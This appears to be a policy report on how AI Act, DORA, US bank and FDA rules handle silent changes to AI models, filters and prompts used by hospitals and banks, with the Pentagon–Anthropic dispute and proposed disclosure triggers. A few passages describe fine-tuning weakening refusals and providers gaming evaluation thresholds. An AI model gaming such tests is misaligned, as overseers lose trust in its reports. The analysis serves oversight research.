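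The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts a finished system on the market. The assistant's provider would normally be the record vendor. The hospital would be the "deployer", and Anthropic would be the provider only of the general-purpose model inside the assistant.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the hospital kept them for exactly six months, it would have deleted the May entry about eight months before the complaint. The duty to keep logs doesn't require the hospital to obtain those that Anthropic holds.

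A hospital can become the legal provider without meaning to. The text of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The first of these could apply to many hospitals, because they often put their own name on a vendor's portal. The third could apply to a hospital that starts using a general office assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first.

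The amended article then requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in a supplier's terms could therefore leave the hospital with a provider's duties and no right to the supplier's help.

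Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its models, tools or other components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This is the most useful provision for tracing changes, because the vendor could use it to ask Anthropic for classifier versions. The hospital is not a party to that agreement, so it would need a separate contract with the vendor to get the same information.

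### When a change counts

Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition applies to changes in any component, so a new prompt, filter, corpus or routing rule can count, as can new weights.

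Applying the definition is harder. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that screens job applicants with a vendor's software. The vendor replaces the software's general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects accuracy. Whether this change meets the definition depends largely on whether such an update was anticipated in the original assessment. In another version, the retailer's own staff change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. These changes add no code or data, but they may still alter the risks.

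The vendor writes the original assessment, so it has some control over which later changes require a new one. If the plan covers "updates to the underlying model", the vendor might replace the model every few months without a new assessment. A plan that named one snapshot of the model would protect the hospital better, but the vendor would have to repeat the assessment whenever the provider retired that snapshot.

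Schnurr also describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and two of the others use that estimate to adjust anaesthetic advice and the threshold for ward alarms. The first vendor retrains its model on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor's plan covers the update, so it does not count as a substantial modification. But the same score now means something slightly different, and the ward system may miss patients it used to catch, although nobody has changed that system. The law applies to each system separately, but the failure comes from the connection between them. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

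A different test applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model. They become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold for this, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes as one third of the computation used to train the original model.

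Almost no hospital vendor will reach that threshold. The computation needed for training is roughly

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.2 3B on up to 9 trillion tokens, so a modifier that trained all the weights would need about 3 trillion. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 8,000 medical consultations. If each had 500 tokens and the model read them three times, the total was 12 million tokens, or one 250,000th of the threshold. The fine-tuning still weakened the model's refusals considerably.

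The threshold is a poor test of whether a guardrail has changed, because it misses all changes to prompts, filters, documents and routing, which require no training. It may still be a reasonable way to decide who should document a new model.

### Banks and medical devices

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Under DORA, a firm remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys technology from someone else. Firms must also record, test, assess and approve changes to their own systems. A bank that edits its assistant's prompt or replaces its retrieval index should probably treat that as a change to its own systems, although the law doesn't mention prompts.

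DORA's rules are weaker on changes made by a supplier. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit, and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. Whether the supplier must report a new safety classifier depends on what those levels measure. If they cover only uptime and speed, a service that starts refusing half of customers' questions about fraud could still meet them. The bank would do better to include the assistant's behaviour in the service levels, for example by requiring it to pass at least 195 of 200 agreed test questions.

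Similarly, American bank regulators said in their June 2023 guidance on third parties that outsourcing a task does not reduce a bank's duty to perform it safely. Aldridge and Krawciw trace current practice for models to SR 11-7, 2011 guidance that calls for independent validation, continuing monitoring and analysis of results. They argue that this approach assumes a validated model will behave consistently until the next review. In their example, a hedge fund trades on signals from another company's language model. The company upgrades the model and the fund's returns shift, but no alarm goes off because every component still works.

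Many financial firms seem unprepared for this. In Aldridge and Krawciw's LinkedIn poll, 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for AI agents, but respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the industry. In regulatory filings, which are better evidence, only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it.

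In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which could include a change to a prompt or filter. The FDA can approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

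Such a plan works well when the manufacturer controls the change. A vendor with a device built on Claude Fable 5 could not have described the August biology classifier in its plan, because it didn't know that Anthropic would build one. The FDA's quality rules are more helpful because, since February 2026, they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard under which manufacturers obtain, where applicable, a written agreement that suppliers will report relevant changes before making them. Manufacturers can usually get this agreement from a supplier of plastic tubes, but to get it for a language model they would have to persuade the provider to announce its classifier updates in advance.

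| Rule | What makes a change count | A changed prompt, filter, corpus or router |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | It was not planned, and it affects compliance or the intended purpose | Can count |
| Commission's threshold for modified models | Training used more than a third of the original computation | Cannot reach the threshold |
| DORA, the firm's own systems | Any change to them | Probably counts |
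| DORA, suppliers of critical functions | A material effect on agreed service levels | Counts only if those levels cover it |
| US bank guidance on models | The bank's own policy on validation and monitoring | Depends on what the bank includes in "the model" |
| FDA device rules | It could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Can count, if the assistant is a device |

The rules that come closest to covering every component depend on someone noticing a change and judging its effect, but a vendor can't judge a change that its own supplier never reported.

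### What the providers' terms leave out

The providers' promises about fixed model names do little to fill this gap. Even Anthropic's promise doesn't cover classifiers or routing. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers published release notes, but only two explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety. Providers can also revise their usage policies without changing any model's version.

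A hospital that gets no notice of a change can still test for one, unless its contract forbids testing. Six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms directly ban using the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products. Among hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

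The broader clauses probably don't apply to a hospital that sends 200 dosing questions through its own assistant, because it isn't building a competing model. A ban on benchmarking is a greater risk, especially if the hospital wants to compare two hosts and publish the results. University researchers and testing companies face more risk than hospitals because their purpose is comparison. Providers sometimes enforce these terms. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

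Cohere earned the highest share of the points available to it on the disclosure scorecard, but it also has the most explicit restriction on testing. A provider can publish a lot about its models and still prevent customers from checking what it published.

The hospital should therefore ask for written permission to test the service at any time, keep the answers, and show the results to regulators, other hospitals and outside experts. This puts little burden on the provider, and the hospital can offer to keep details of any security weakness confidential until the provider has fixed it.

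### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Even a very large customer may not get the terms it wants. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military systems.

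Part of the argument concerned the same dependence that worries the hospital. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Lawfare reported that the government also feared undisclosed guardrails that reflected the company's moral views.

The evidence in court did not support the fear of remote changes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplies the Pentagon's version of Claude but can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts once the Pentagon has deployed it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before it goes into use. One safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the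 scores. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The Pentagon thus had much of what the hospital lacks, including a fixed model, its own tests before every replacement, and no outside filter that could change overnight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was in a position more like the hospital's. In 2025 it was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a filter built for the general public may not allow for them. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

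On 27 August 2026, the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law the Pentagon had used. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have limited the law to deceptive or subversive acts, which would exclude a supplier openly enforcing its terms.

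On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The second designation stands while the court considers the petition. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

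The two courts applied different laws, but they also considered Anthropic's control over different versions of the model. The district court looked at the version already in use, which Anthropic could not change, while the appeals court looked at the next one, which Anthropic would train. The difference matters to other customers. A hospital that holds its own copy of a model is safe from silent updates, but it will eventually want a better model and will have to accept whatever limits the developer has built into it. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. That is true of every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

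### Disclosure triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous new ability appears | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
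| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy or tool | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would help the hospital most, because nobody has to measure an effect before disclosing the change. Anthropic's hidden limit on AI development affected too few requests for most drift tests to detect, but a component trigger would have required Anthropic to disclose it if it fell within the listed parts. The list omits serving software, which can also change a model's answers, so providers could leave undisclosed some of the changes that customers find hardest to explain.

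The work involved is a reasonable objection. If the hospital's provider, host, vendor and drug publisher each reported five changes a week, staff would receive more than 1,000 notices a year and soon stop reading them. The notices would have to be machine-readable so that the hospital's system could rerun the right tests automatically. The capability trigger requires even more work, and it could discourage improvements. Anthropic's August update unblocked so many harmless biology questions that it might have triggered a full re-evaluation before more patients could get useful answers.

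Security is a weaker objection, at least to the component trigger, because a provider could fix a dangerous bypass first and still report the change within the fixed period.

Providers could also game the thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider might keep its results steady on the official tests while behaviour changed elsewhere, and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones. A provider could also split a large change into small updates. If a drop of 2 percentage points in refusals triggers a duty to report, five updates could each lower refusals by 1.5 points, for a total of 7.5, without the provider having to report any of them. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, rather than the previous one, would prevent this.

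They also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or research. Testers might have to explain their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude a bank or private hospital that tests a service it pays for, so explicitly protecting customers' tests would be better.

### Vendor attestation and replay

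Aldridge and Krawciw's proposals for finance include attestation by vendors and a way to detect drift without seeing a model's weights. Their drift measure concerns systems that make numerical decisions, such as how much of each share to buy. They define regret in terms of how far the results depend on information about costs, and show that it equals a covariance added up along a path. In simplified form,

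R = ∫₀¹ K(t) dt,

where K(t) measures how closely costs and decisions move together when the costs are only a fraction t as uncertain as in reality.

A fund can calculate K(1) from its ordinary records. If the system's decisions respond linearly to costs, K(t) is t × K(1) and the regret is half of K(1). For other systems, K(1) is only an upper limit on the regret. To find the exact figure, the fund has to know what the system would have decided in situations that never happened. That requires replay access, the ability to send the system inputs of the fund's own choosing, but the vendor doesn't have to reveal any weights. The published demonstrations of the measure use synthetic data, so its performance on a real trading system is still unknown.

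The formula doesn't carry over to the hospital, because its assistant writes sentences, but replay access would still be valuable. If the hospital had the right to run saved prompts on the version that was live in May 2027, it could compare answers with and without the medicines policy. The provider would have to keep the old weights, filters and serving software for as long as complaints usually take to arrive. Storage is a small part of the cost, since a model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up about a terabyte. Keeping old software working and finding processors to run it would cost more. Old versions may also have known weaknesses, but the provider could limit replay to prompts the customer had already sent and logged.

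A vendor's attestation could simply be a signed monthly list of the versions it used, with the date and time of each change. Unlike hardware attestation, it would rest on the vendor's word, but the hospital would still have something to enforce, because a false statement could be a breach of contract. The vendor would then have a reason to demand the same list from its own suppliers. If Anthropic refused to supply classifier versions, the vendor would have to write "not supplied" beside that component, and the hospital would know about the gap before signing the contract.

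Most hospitals are too small to get such terms from a provider alone. They have more influence over the vendor, which has to win their business, and they could negotiate together through a purchasing group. The AI Act also allows the AI Office to publish free, voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. If those terms included a dated list of component versions, permission to test and a period of replay access, a small vendor could ask for them as the standard instead of writing its own.
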